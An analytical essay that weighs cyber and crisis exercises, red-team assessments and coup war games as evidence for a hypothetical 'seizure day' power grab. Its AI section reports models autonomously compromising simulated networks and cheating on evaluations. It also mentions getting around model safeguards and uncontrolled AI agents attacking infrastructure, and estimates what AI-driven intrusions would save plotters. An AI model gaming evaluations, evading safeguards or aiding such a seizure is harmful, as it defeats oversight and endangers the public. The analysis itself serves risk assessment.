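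Organisers build the systems, so they can save time in a two-day exercise by telling the red team about the layout and weaknesses beforehand. Real attackers would have to discover these in secret, which may be most of their work, so a red team's success with such help is weak evidence that outsiders could have succeeded without it.

Besides keeping services available, a team has to report clearly to its superiors, judge whether a countermeasure is lawful, and answer the press while its technicians fight the intruders. These tasks make the exercise more like a national crisis than a purely technical contest would be, but they also make the final score harder to interpret.

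The 16 teams faced about 8,000 attacks in 2026, an average of about 500 each. If each of the two days had eight hours of play, the average team would have faced a new attack about every two minutes. At that rate, many of the attacks must have been small or automated. The total measures how busy the defenders were, not how many attacks worked.

### Why a ranking is not a success rate

*Latvia-Singapore team claim top spot at NATO's Locked Shields 2026* (2026), an account by the Latvian telephone company LMT, reports that the joint team from Latvia and Singapore came first in 2026. *Locked Shields 2026* (Szöllősy, 2026) puts the Hungarian and Korean team ninth. Neither result shows how often the red team succeeded, because a rank only compares a team with the others. The ninth-placed team could have kept its power grid running almost throughout, or lost it for hours while seven other teams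 did worse.

The mixture of tasks makes the problem worse, because any score that combines defence with other work can put a team ahead of one that kept its services running for longer. In a hypothetical example, half of a team's score depends on keeping services running and half on reports, legal advice and public statements. Team A keeps its services up 80 percent of the time but earns only 50 percent of the other marks, so it scores 65 (0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 50). Team B keeps its services up 70 percent of the time but earns 90 percent of the other marks, so it scores 80.

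Comparing scores between years is risky too. NATO CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025) describes a redesigned scoring system that rewards collaboration and resilience, so a team could score higher than the year before without stopping any more attacks.

To estimate attack success, a researcher would need to know how many times attackers attempted each kind of damage, how many attempts worked, and how long each service was down. Evaluating the seizure-day claim would also require knowing how often those outages overlapped.

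### Conditions that help each side

Locked Shields differs from a real national attack in ways that help both sides.

| In the exercise | In a real national attack | Side the exercise favours |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders have about nine days to learn their systems | Many staff have run their systems for years | Attacker |
| Organisers can brief the red team on weaknesses | Attackers have to find weaknesses in secret | Attacker |
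| The red team has permission and a place to start | Attackers risk discovery and arrest for months | Attacker |
| Virtual services have few manual substitutes | Staff can use paper, radios and hand-operated switches | Attacker |
| Defenders know which days the attack will come | Staff may be asleep, on leave or busy with something else | Defender |
| More than 4,000 people take part, for 16 teams | Few institutions have so many specialists on duty | Defender |
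| Teams can rebuild software on virtual machines | Damaged equipment may need spare parts and crews | Defender |

The total averages about 250 people per team, though the number of defenders is lower because the total includes some organisers. Even 125 people would be a large security staff for a court system or a regional water company.

Most of the attacker's advantages in the exercise concern the months before an attack, while most of the defender's concern the day itself. The red team's success would therefore be little evidence of whether plotters could secretly get into position, and a good performance by 16 prepared teams is little evidence of how a ministry's night shift would perform.

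### Five months inside a federal organisation

In CISA's SILENTSHIELD assessments, a red team attacks a real organisation without notice, imitates a foreign state's hackers and measures how long it can stay inside undetected. In early 2023 CISA began assessing a large civilian organisation in the US federal government. It published the results without naming the organisation.

The red team gained full control of one part of the network but couldn't get from there into the main office network. It got into the office network by a separate route and eventually controlled it too, including some of the organisation's most sensitive servers, none of which had noticeable extra protection.

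The red team also used the organisation's connections to get an account at a partner organisation. The account didn't have enough privileges to go further, but the team then reached a computer at another organisation through that partner. CISA notes that audits rarely examine such paths between organisations. This is the assessment's most worrying result for the seizure-day claim, because plotters who could move between agencies would need fewer separate break-ins. But shutting down an agency would take far more than access to one of its computers.

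After five months, the red team told the organisation's security centre about the intrusion. The centre didn't appear to be actively investigating it, even though the team had by then switched to a wider and often cruder range of methods to attract attention. Five months is a minimum because the red team ended the secret phase itself, and it is unknown how much longer the team could have stayed hidden.

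Some staff and security software noticed parts of the intrusion, so it was not entirely undetected. System administrators spent weeks looking into odd network behaviour, but the security centre didn't know about their investigation. Security software blocked several of the red team's tools, but staff didn't always review its alerts. The organisation also took more than two weeks to fix a known flaw after CISA warned its contacts there.

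Cyber Storm players had similar trouble recognising that incidents at different organisations belonged to one attack, but here the evidence was all inside one organisation. A single conversation between the administrators and the security centre might have started a proper search, so the red team's concealment was less secure than its five-month duration suggests. The red team could also see the administrators investigating, and changed its arrangements to avoid them.

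The red team spent about the last three months of the assessment working with the defenders. It held weekly discussions with senior technical staff, and the organisation's response times improved measurably. Staff rebuilt whole groups of servers and removed more than 30 percent of the accounts that software used to run services. These changes made the organisation harder to attack, but it could make them only after it learned of the intrusion.

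The assessment covered only one organisation, whose weaknesses may have been unusual. The red team also didn't risk police or foreign intelligence agencies noticing its preparations. Above all, CISA tested access and concealment, not disruption. An intruder with that much control could probably have done serious damage, but the assessment doesn't show how long the organisation's essential work would have stopped.

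### AI models on simulated networks

The red teams so far consisted of skilled people. If AI models can do the same work, a small group could attempt many more intrusions. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models for part of this ability on simulated company networks.

One of these networks, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers (The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*). An attacker must complete 32 steps to get from first exploration to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten (AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*).

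The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and had also completed a second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. The second network includes operational technology, computer systems that control industrial equipment. The earlier version had got stuck in that network's ordinary office systems.

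"The Last Ones" had no active defenders, and the models were not penalised for setting off alerts. AISI describes both networks as small and undefended, with the attacker already inside. An attacker that finishes in 6 of 10 attempts under these conditions might do much worse against an organisation with competent staff monitoring its network overnight.

AISI then built a harder network, "Zero Energy", with stronger security controls and no planted route for the attacker. Building it took five months, and AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. In December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An older OpenAI model failed every time.

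The Astra models carried out original security research during the attack, which AISI hadn't seen on its earlier networks. One objection to the earlier tests, that models could only exploit weaknesses someone had left for them, therefore no longer holds. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI considers the result a lower bound on what the models can do.

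But "Zero Energy" had no security team to respond to what the automated protection on its computers found. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, and the organisers had switched off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons (Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026)). The goal was administrative control of one part of the network, so the models didn't have to keep anything out of service.

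Errors in the test environment matter because models sometimes succeed by exploiting the test itself. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as warning that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But Haigh also said the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

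GPT-6 Astra's perfect record on "Zero Energy" doesn't extend to every product it might meet in a real organisation. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which the security company Irregular gave the model objectives against current commercial software and hardware, with no planted weaknesses. The model succeeded on 63 percent of the challenges that Irregular classed as easy, compared with 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

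Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* also mentions a real case, an "AI-powered hack" after which Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which has its own defenders, lost some online services for days. Few details are public. Losing some online services is much less serious than being unable to function, and the department is only one part of the government.

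### The labour needed to attack many organisations

Eligible Receiver gives a rough idea of how much work an attack took before AI. Thirty specialists working for up to three months comes to at most seven and a half years of one person's work. With that much work, the red team got into many systems across the military. But NSA specialists are hard to hire, and the systems they attacked belonged to one department and shared weaknesses. Attacking courts, telephone companies and power utilities would involve more varied systems and probably take more work for each target.

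If plotters wanted to break into the networks of 40 organisations, and each took three people five months, the work would occupy 50 people for a year. These figures are invented, except for the five months, which is how long CISA's team spent in secret at one organisation. Recruiting 50 skilled people for a coup without anyone talking would be hard. The plotters would need fewer people if the organisations shared suppliers or passwords, and more if the attack also required planning effects on physical equipment.

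AI could cut this labour sharply. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on "Zero Energy", which covers only one stage of the work, took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so 40 such runs would cost about $6,700. If that stage made up 40 percent of the labour and AI did all of it, the plotters would need 30 people instead of 50. To get down to a handful, they would also need AI to do most of the rest, including gaining entry, avoiding security teams and working out how to keep each institution from functioning.

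Speed might help plotters more than the low cost. Human attackers can need months to get into position, and they have to stay hidden throughout. If a model could go from entry to control within a day, the group could start all 40 intrusions shortly before the seizure, giving defenders much less time to find them. Timing the intrusions would be harder, though, because run times vary. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, about a third of its median, and GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours. Plotters would have to wait for the slowest intrusions while the early ones risked discovery, or begin the seizure before all their access was ready.

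The group would also need a model whose safeguards don't block the attack. AISI tested the Astra models with their safeguards disabled, but the public versions have them. An insider at an AI company might be able to get around these. Others might only have to wait, because Haigh expects openly downloadable models with similar abilities during 2027. Defenders will have those models too, and can use them to look for weaknesses in their own networks before anyone attacks.

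## How well earlier exercises matched the events that followed

Another way to judge exercises is to compare them with later disasters of the kind they rehearsed. The public record has no cyberattack on the scale of the GridEx or Cyber Storm scenarios, so the best comparisons are a hurricane and a pandemic. American officials had rehearsed something very similar shortly before each.

### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

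In July 2004, about 300 officials spent eight days in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, planning for an invented hurricane called Pam. In the scenario, a slow Category 3 storm put New Orleans under 10 to 20 feet of water. IEM, a disaster consulting firm, had 53 days to work out the consequences, and the officials based their plans on its figures. IEM intended the scripted damage to be a realistic projection.

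Hurricane Katrina struck thirteen months later, also as a Category 3 storm. *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006), a statement to a Senate committee by IEM's president, Beriwal, compares the firm's projections with what happened. The figures below come from that statement, and those for Katrina were provisional.

| Measure | Pam projection | Katrina result | Error in the projection |
|---|---|---|---|
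| Deaths in Louisiana | 61,290 | About 1,100 | About 56 times too high |
| Share of people who left before landfall | 36% | 80–90% | Less than half the true share |
| People in Louisiana without electricity | 786,359 | 881,400 | 11% too low |
| People in public shelters before landfall | 55,000 | About 60,000 | 8% too low |
| Schoolchildren displaced | 252,327 | More than 247,000 | About 2% too high |
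| Debris in Louisiana | 12.5 million tons | 22 million tons | 43% too low |
| Closure of the offshore oil port | 2–3 days | 5 days | About half the true time |

More than 3,000 people were still missing when Beriwal gave her statement, but *Tropical Cyclone Report Hurricane Katrina* (Knabb, Rhome and Brown, 2023) put the toll at 1,392 deaths across all the affected states. Pam's projection for Louisiana alone was 44 times that number. An earlier FEMA work plan had allowed for 5,000 deaths in New Orleans, according to *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the Senate's inquiry into Katrina. That was also too high, but by much less, so the projected toll depended heavily on who made the estimate.

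Far more people left than IEM expected, but a rough calculation suggests that this accounts for the smaller part of the error in projected deaths. Pam covered 1.9 million residents and tourists, so about 1.2 million of them would have stayed (1.9 million × 0.64), and about 5 percent of those would have died. If 10 to 20 percent of the same population stayed for Katrina, the 1,100 deaths were between 0.3 and 0.6 percent of the 190,000 to 380,000 people who stayed. That is a third to a sixth of the projected number of people staying, and roughly a ninth to a seventeenth of the projected death rate among them. Pam's storm moved more slowly than Katrina, and slower storms push up more water, which may explain some of the remaining gap.

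The exercise never tested the evacuation figure because the planners had dropped pre-landfall evacuation from the programme. Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006) reported that Senator Collins, who chaired the committee, blamed FEMA's funding cuts and said they had also led the planners to simulate a less severe storm. Witnesses told the inquiry that other studies and plans already covered evacuation.

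The projection of deaths may also have proved too high partly because it encouraged evacuation. Two days before Katrina's landfall, FEMA cited Pam's projected 60,000 deaths in a briefing and warned that the real storm would be worse. New Orleans then ordered the first mandatory evacuation in its history. Beriwal gives much of the credit for the high turnout to weather forecasters and the media, but thinks Pam's death toll also influenced officials. Her firm had produced that figure, so she had an interest in saying this. If she is right, the projection was useful partly because it was frightening, which does not show that it was accurate.

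IEM foresaw the problems at hospitals but badly underestimated their scale. The scenario included overcrowded hospitals whose generators ran out of fuel or failed before anyone could move the patients. IEM expected the storm to affect only 15 percent of hospitals across thirteen parishes. Two weeks after Katrina, only 3 of the 29 medical facilities in the two parishes around New Orleans were fully working.

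### The missing bus drivers

Pam's most accurate warning was about buses. At a follow-up workshop in July 2005, Joseph Matthews, New Orleans's emergency preparedness chief, said the city had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers and hadn't finished negotiating with other transport companies. Participants called for 600 buses and 1,200 drivers to be ready 50 hours before a storm arrived, and judged their transport planning to be less than 10 percent complete. The Senate inquiry found that no level of government followed through.

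Katrina arrived a month later. Rescue teams used a method from the Pam workshops, carrying people to the nearest dry ground so that others could take them from there. Many of those people then waited for days without food or water because no vehicles came for them.

The warning about a shortage of bus drivers correctly identified the type of problem and its location, but it was barely a forecast, because the shortage already existed in July and would last into August unless somebody hired more drivers. The workshop helped by getting the person who knew about the shortage to tell the people who would depend on those buses. The wider problem was already familiar, since a 2002 FEMA study had found that about 100,000 people in the area had no transport.

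The workshops had not yet covered security, command and control, communications, or how the government would keep working. These subjects matter most to the seizure-day claim, so the match between Pam and Katrina is little evidence of what exercises can predict about them.

### Crimson Contagion and COVID-19

In August 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) held a four-day exercise called Crimson Contagion. Nineteen federal departments and agencies, twelve states and 87 hospitals took part. In the scenario, tourists caught a new strain of influenza in China and carried it around the world. The exercise began at the point in the scenario 47 days after the first American case. Four and a half months later, on 30 December 2019, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) learned of the outbreak that became COVID-19, according to a report by the Senate Homeland Security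 and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022).

The exercise's main finding was that HHS was supposed to lead the response to a pandemic but lacked the authority to assign work to other departments and had too little money to pay them for it (HHS, *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report*, 2020). HHS and FEMA sent the White House somewhat different briefings for senior leaders, and officials didn't know which to rely on. States were unsure which channels to use for requests and reports.

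HHS also warned that the United States couldn't make enough masks, needles, syringes or vaccine for a severe pandemic, and that other countries would be trying to buy the same goods. Players didn't know how much the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industrial production, would help.

HHS officials later told GAO, the congressional auditor, that they had been unable to act on these findings before they had to respond to COVID-19, so the organisation that responded to the pandemic was much the same as the one in the exercise. GAO interviewed officials from six FEMA regions and ten states about the early response for *Biodefense* (2021). Officials from five of the regions and eight of the states described poor coordination between emergency managers and public health agencies, particularly over supplies. Officials from all ten states and five of the regions reported problems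 with information.

One quite specific match involved health data from the states. During the exercise, federal officials asked some states how many ventilators were in use, which those states did not track. In January 2021, GAO reported that the government still had no process for making sure states collected health data in a standard form, and that the data it received were often incomplete and inconsistent.

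But Crimson Contagion was also falsely reassuring about public information. HHS counted this among the exercise's successes because the CDC had used several channels to reach the public and federal agencies had coordinated their messages. In the real pandemic, GAO found conflicting statements from the White House and federal health officials. The exercise presumably tested whether press officers could agree on a text, which is easier than getting political leaders to follow it.

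The exercise also missed one of the first situations in which confusion over authority arose. When the first flight bringing Americans home from Wuhan landed, agencies within HHS were unsure who was in charge at the quarantine facility. HHS had never rehearsed bringing citizens home during a pandemic. Players in the exercise had correctly found that responsibilities were unclear, but not where this would cause trouble.

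The scenario's forecast of 110 million illnesses, 7.7 million hospital admissions and 586,000 deaths in the United States is harder to test, because those figures depend on how infectious and deadly the planners made their imaginary virus. Comparing them with the toll of COVID-19 would mostly show whether the planners had happened to choose a similar disease, so any error would be weak evidence about their skill as forecasters.

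FEMA's review of the pandemic found that earlier federal preparations had not adequately anticipated the size of the national response. States normally help each other in a disaster, but during the pandemic they were all short of the same supplies at once. A simultaneous cyberattack could cause a similar problem for utilities that count on borrowing crews and equipment from their neighbours. An exercise would not reveal this problem if it covered only one region, or if the people running the exercise played the part of a helpful neighbour.

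### Comparing grid exercises with real blackouts

Katrina also provides a rough check on the long emergencies in GridEx. According to Knabb and colleagues, the storm left about three million people without electricity, some for several weeks. Outages that long are therefore realistic for some customers after widespread physical destruction, though not necessarily after an attack by software alone.

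The two weeks and the month in the GridEx scripts were not forecasts of how long customers would be without power. A faster restoration after the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 would therefore not show that the scripts were wrong, although that blackout seems a more natural comparison because it affected whole countries.

Britain's planning figures are easier to test against real events because they estimate how long a national restart would take. But if operators can import power from a neighbouring grid, trust their computers and reuse undamaged equipment, their restart time is closer to a best case than to a forecast of recovery from an attack.

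### Where the accurate predictions came from

One explanation for these results is that exercises predict organisational problems better than the size of a disaster. Players bring their real plans, powers and working relationships, while the exercise designers choose the damage. The bus drivers and the confusion over HHS's authority fit this explanation well, as does the projection of deaths in Pam.

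Several of Pam's other estimates were close to what happened in Hurricane Katrina. IEM's figures for power cuts, shelters and displaced schoolchildren were within about 11 percent of the actual ones. It also expected 57 chemical plants to shut down, and the storm closed more than 50. IEM supplied these figures itself, but it could base them on years of scientific research into flooding in New Orleans and on what it knew about who and what lay in the water's path.

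A better explanation is that a number in a scenario is only as accurate as the model behind it. Where water goes depends on the height of the land and the strength of the storm, which scientists can measure. How many people leave, and how many of the rest survive, also depends on decisions people make under pressure, and IEM's estimates of these were much less accurate. Physical estimates can also be wrong, as the one for debris was.

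Damage is harder to predict in a cyber exercise than in a hurricane exercise, because planners have no long record of national attacks from which to estimate how many telephone exchanges would fail or how soon, and an adversary can change tactics in response to the defence. The damage in cyber exercise scripts therefore deserves less trust than the flood map from the Hurricane Pam exercise, and perhaps less than Pam's death toll. Readers also have no standard correction to apply, such as assuming that planners exaggerate, because Pam's planners greatly overestimated the deaths but underestimated the debris and the harm to hospitals.

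The organisational findings carry over better to real events because they describe existing conditions. If a utility has no second way to reach its regulator during an exercise, it will have none in an attack the following month. The finding loses value as people fix the fault, or as staff and rules change. The praise for public information in Crimson Contagion shows that findings of strength need more caution. Anyone can check whether a legal power or a driver is missing, but success under simulated pressure may not last under real pressure.

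### Whether the matches are a selected sample

People remember Pam and Crimson Contagion because a similar disaster followed each one. They tend to stop discussing exercises whose disasters never came, so the famous matches can make exercises look more predictive than they are.

GAO found 74 exercises on biological threats involving more than one federal department between 2009 and 2019. Of the 71 whose scenario it could identify, 22 were about natural influenza, 24 about deliberate attacks, 13 about other natural human diseases, and 12 about animals or plants. Influenza exercises therefore averaged two a year. Whenever a respiratory virus pandemic had begun, a recent exercise would probably have resembled it, so the timing of Crimson Contagion is much less remarkable than it seems.

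Its findings about coordination were also easy to predict. GAO examined 19 after-action reports, 11 from exercises and 8 from real outbreaks, and sorted 155 problems that involved more than one department. Of these, 128 concerned coordination, the handling of information, or plans and capabilities. The same three categories covered most of the difficulties in the early response to COVID-19, but someone who had never attended an exercise could have correctly predicted poor coordination. According to the Senate committee's 2022 report, experts had warned for decades that planning deficiencies would hamper a response.

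GAO's comparison is better evidence than a famous anecdote. GAO chose the exercise reports by type of threat, number of agencies and kind of plan, so it did not simply pick the ones that matched later events. But the sample was small, and GAO says the results don't apply to all such reports. The auditors also already knew how the pandemic had gone when they did the sorting, and headings as broad as "manage information" make a match easy to find.

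Exercises improve on a safe guess when their findings are specific. The findings that New Orleans had buses but no drivers and that HHS could not assign work to other departments could both have been false, and they showed officials what to fix. A fair test of exercises would concentrate on findings like these.

Predictive validity is how closely an instrument's results agree with what later happens. To measure it for exercises or war games, researchers would need to start from a complete list of exercises and record each prediction before the event. They would then count the warnings that came true, the warnings that didn't, and the problems that no exercise had identified. They would also have to count strengths, such as the 70 that GAO found in its 19 reports, because each implies a prediction that something will work next time. Finally, they would compare the exercises' score with that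 of experts who had only read the existing plans.

Warnings that people acted on would need to be assessed separately. If an exercise shows that a city has too few drivers for an evacuation, and the city hires more and the evacuation then goes smoothly, simply counting which predicted failures occurred would misclassify the warning as a false alarm, even though the exercise had served its purpose.

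Poor records would make such a study difficult. GAO could get after-action reports or other detailed documents for only 42 of its 74 exercises, and for just half of those on influenza. Agencies said that nobody had written reports for some exercises and that they couldn't find the reports for others. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, add that agencies have no standard way to conduct these reviews or record their findings, and that worries about liability hinder insightful reviews. The missing reports may well include some of the least flattering. A study based on the rest could underrate exercises if the lost findings would have come true, or overrate them if not.

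## What exercises about contested power add

In the GridEx and Cyber Storm scenarios described so far, the attacker is outside the government and the whole government wants to stop the attack, so players never have to work out who the government is. The attacker was an invented hostile state in GridEx VIII and a coalition of activist hackers in Cyber Storm I. CISA calls the attacker in Cyber Storm IX only an "adversary", but the 35 federal departments and agencies, 11 states and nine partner countries that took part were all responding to it. According to the American Public Power Association, the GridEx VIII recommendations are addressed to the industry and its "government partners".

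On a seizure day, people would be asking exactly that. Some findings from these exercises would still hold, while others would not.

### Findings that assume one government

GridEx raised doubts about the energy secretary's emergency orders to utilities. A faster and clearer channel for those orders could resolve the doubts, but if two people claimed to be president, it would also help whichever of them controlled the Department of Energy.

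Military help is also less certain. The U.S. Naval War College's *Navy Private Sector Critical Infrastructure War Game Report* (2017) found that once an attack caused physical damage or deaths, companies relied heavily on local emergency managers and on state resources such as the National Guard. Governors normally command the Guard, but the president can call it into federal service, so in a struggle for power both may want the same troops at the same time.

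Advice on public messages assumes that officials want people to hear one consistent story, but rival claimants to power would each tell the public to ignore the other. Similarly, utilities restore service to military bases early because bases protect the country, but during a seizure of power this would help the constitutional government only if the base's commander were loyal to it.

The findings about equipment don't depend on who governs. Two data links that run through the same building are just as vulnerable under one president as another, and a company with no backup contact list is just as hard to reach.

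### The Transition Integrity Project

A few exercises have simulated a struggle for power. The Transition Integrity Project's *Preventing a Disrupted Presidential Election and Transition* (2020) reports on four of them, held in June 2020, about the weeks between that year's presidential election and the inauguration. The 67 players included former senior officials, campaigners and journalists from both parties. They formed seven teams of two or three, representing the Trump and Biden campaigns, each party's elected officials, federal employees, the media and the public.

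Teams could attempt any move. The other teams argued about whether it would work, a control group judged the arguments, and a roll of the dice added luck. In one game, a roll determined that more than four million people had joined protests in support of Biden. This turnout was unscripted, but it depended on odds the organisers had guessed rather than on any measurement, so the players' choices are better evidence than results like this one.

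| Starting point | How the game ended |
|---|---|
| No clear winner | Two claimants to the presidency on Inauguration Day |
| Clear Biden win | Transfer of power, with Trump's team turning to pardons and self-protection |
| Trump wins the Electoral College but loses the popular vote | Two claimants to the presidency on Inauguration Day |
| Narrow Biden win | A hostile but successful transfer of power |

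The organisers chose the starting points, so two unresolved endings in four games don't imply a 50 percent risk. The events that decided the games are more informative. Each campaign's first move was often decisive because it established a story about who had won. In the fourth game, four Republican senators recognised Biden's victory, the Joint Chiefs of Staff let it be known that they had discussed resigning, and the Secret Service escorted Trump out of the White House. Each of these actions depended on a few people's judgement about whom to obey.

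None of the game summaries mentions an attack on infrastructure. But participants noted that a president could restrict internet communications in the name of national security. Plotters who already hold office might therefore be able to order some of the disruption that outsiders would have to cause by hacking.

The project correctly expected a fight over the congressional session of 6 January 2021. A crowd attacked the Capitol that day, but no such attack appears in the project's game summaries. As in the pandemic exercise, the players identified the weak point in the procedure but didn't foresee what would happen there.

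Critics called the project partisan. *The Militant Left’s Plan to Disrupt the 2020 Presidential Election* (2020), from the conservative group Judicial Watch, presented it as a plan for taking power outside the lawful election process. The group's *Left Threatens Violence Over Election Loss* called the project's report "ostensibly non-partisan" and said it cast Trump as the villain. The report came out before the first of these criticisms and doesn't answer them directly, but it says that the project took no position on how people should vote and concentrated on Trump because the main threat seemed to come from his administration.

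The report gives the critics some support, since a footnote calls the Electoral College "profoundly anti-democratic". But it doesn't show only one side behaving badly. In the third game, Biden's team withdrew its concession and encouraged western states to secede unless Congress agreed to reforms.

The design of the exercises is a bigger problem than their politics. The organisers wanted both campaigns to play aggressively, and they admitted that the game may have rewarded refusing to compromise. They left out detailed legal strategy and had too few players from the states. One finding was that the military refused to support Trump's team, though some games ended with active-duty troops in American cities. Participants also worried that the refusal reflected the caution they had just seen from real commanders. The exercises are therefore weak evidence of how the military would choose.

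### A coup attempt with defecting troops

On 6 January 2023, two years after the attack on the Capitol, former officials gathered for an exercise in a mock-up of the White House Situation Room at a Washington hotel. Claremont McKenna College traces the idea to a newspaper article in which three retired generals warned of a deadlier insurrection after the 2024 election. The Vet Voice Foundation, which organised the exercise, writes in *War Game*, its page about a documentary on the event, that the players had served under five presidents and that their role-play was unscripted.

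In the scenario, a sitting president has narrowly won re-election, and the loser calls on his supporters and the armed forces to help him take power. Breakaway Army and National Guard units and paramilitary groups try to stop Congress from certifying the result, according to The Nation's *“War Game” Offers a Glimpse of What May Happen if Trump Loses*, whose author is a friend of one of the film's directors. *The US Government Responds to a Military-Backed Coup in New Documentary* (2024) reports that the president, played by former Montana governor Steve Bullock, had six hours to save the constitutional order without starting a civil war.

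The organisers scripted the defections, so the exercise is no evidence of how likely troops are to defect. It can show how leaders weigh their options when they can't be sure which units will obey. The plotters also had soldiers, which the small group in the seizure-day claim lacks.

Janessa Goldbeck, who runs the foundation, said there had been "a lot of pushback" claiming that discussing the subject was disrespectful to troops and veterans. GPS Daily's *Jan 6 role-play film 'War Game' brings terrifying warning to Sundance* also reports the generals' view that no one could dismiss the possibility of rogue units organising themselves. Their view is a reasonable answer to the pushback, since an exercise about a rare betrayal doesn't imply that most soldiers are planning one. The cameras are more of a concern for the evidence, because former politicians who know they are being filmed may be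 more careful, or more theatrical, than they would be in private.

### The Democracy Futures Project

In May and June 2024, the Brennan Center's *The Democracy Futures Project* ran five exercises about an elected president who abuses the powers of the office. The 175 participants included former governors, cabinet members and generals. Barton Gellman, one of the project's leaders, describes the exercises in an article republished by the Brennan Center. Each session lasted six hours and had about 35 players, divided into Red (the president's side), Blue (the opposition) and Nonaligned teams. The organisers based the starting scenarios on Trump's return to office and asked the players acting as president to follow his public promises.

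One game opened on Inauguration Day, with the president demanding that the military clear protesters from the streets. He wanted to call up the National Guard in all 50 states. A Blue governor deployed her Guard under her own authority to keep it from him, and urged its commander to disobey. A Red governor also objected, because he wanted his soldiers at home for emergencies. He pointed out that many of them were police officers, firefighters and paramedics in civilian life. A state recovering from a cyberattack would need the same people.

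The chairman of the Joint Chiefs asked what the mission was and what rules would govern the use of force, without refusing or immediately obeying. The president fired him, then fired a second general who had warned that a full call-up would use about half the forces set aside for foreign emergencies. The president eventually dropped the full call-up, the defense secretary drafted orders that looked lawful, and the generals carried them out. Only a roll of two 20-sided dice prevented serious bloodshed.

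Red overwhelmed Blue in two of the five games by acting on many fronts at once, while Blue relied heavily on lawsuits that were too slow. A separate simulation designed by Benjamin Radd, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, had a similar result. Seven Days reported that he described the defenders as "decentralized and leaderless" and the president's side as fast-moving. These results suggest that speed helps people who already control a government. They don't show that a group outside government could act as quickly, because Red could fire officials and issue orders from the start.

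InfluenceWatch classifies the project as left-of-center. One participant wrote in the New Republic article *Here's How President Trump Would Run Roughshod Over Our Democracy* that the project's main lesson was to get out the vote for Kamala Harris, which is an odd conclusion for a nonpartisan exercise. The organisers say that the Brennan Center backed no candidate and predicted no winner, that colleagues were also planning for a Democratic victory, and that only Republicans or former Republicans played the president.

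That last precaution helps less than it seems to, because Republicans who agree to join such a game may be unusually critical of Trump. The writer Reed Galen, who played on the Red team, calls Trump's circle "ideological freaks" in *America's Dark Future*. Players like him might play Red as more ruthless than the people they were imitating, but they might also miss moves that real loyalists would think of.

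Conservatives held their own exercises on the 2024 election and transition that June, according to the Heritage Foundation. Running the same scenario with both groups' players would be a better check for bias than either side's assurance that it is neutral.

### When nobody knows who is attacking

The exercises about contested power had no infrastructure attack, but RAND, an American research organisation, has run exercises with a large one and an unknown attacker. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of one scenario in which players acted as the president's most senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. In the second half, set a week later, players learned that AI agents outside anyone's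 control were responsible.

Until then, the players' preferred responses contradicted each other. If China had attacked, they thought the United States should treat it as an act of war and move to prevent Chinese action around Taiwan. If terrorists had attacked, they wanted an international coalition that might include China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks.

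Players also looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. In all four runs they considered shutting down vulnerable systems, but doubted that the government could do this selectively. Such precautionary shutdowns could add to the outage that plotters want.

About 50 people took part across the four runs, and by RAND's count 17 were current or former government officials. One run had a single official among its twelve players, so the findings partly reflect what analysts think officials would do. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a compatible result from senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Faced with AI-enabled attacks by criminals, and without an agreed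 threshold for a national crisis, these officials spent time debating what they were dealing with instead of responding.

This confusion could help plotters, particularly if the government looked abroad for the culprit. RAND's report doesn't mention any player suspecting people inside the American government. But plotters can't stay anonymous for long, because to take power they have to tell people to obey them. Whoever claims authority during the blackout becomes an obvious suspect. Plotters could instead blame a foreign enemy and claim emergency powers. The Transition Integrity Project's players had already seen that foreign interference, real or invented, could serve as a pretext.

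### Why expectations matter in a coup

A coup's success depends on whether soldiers and officials obey the people who claim to be in charge. Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power*, studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. Officers want to avoid being on the losing side, so they try to guess whom the others will support.

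A simple example shows how this works. Suppose an officer thinks the plotters will win with probability p. Joining a successful coup is worth 1 to the officer, and joining a failed one costs 3. Staying loyal costs 1 if the coup succeeds and nothing if it fails. Joining is then worth p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3, and staying loyal is worth −p. The officer joins only if

4p − 3 > −p, which means p > 0.6

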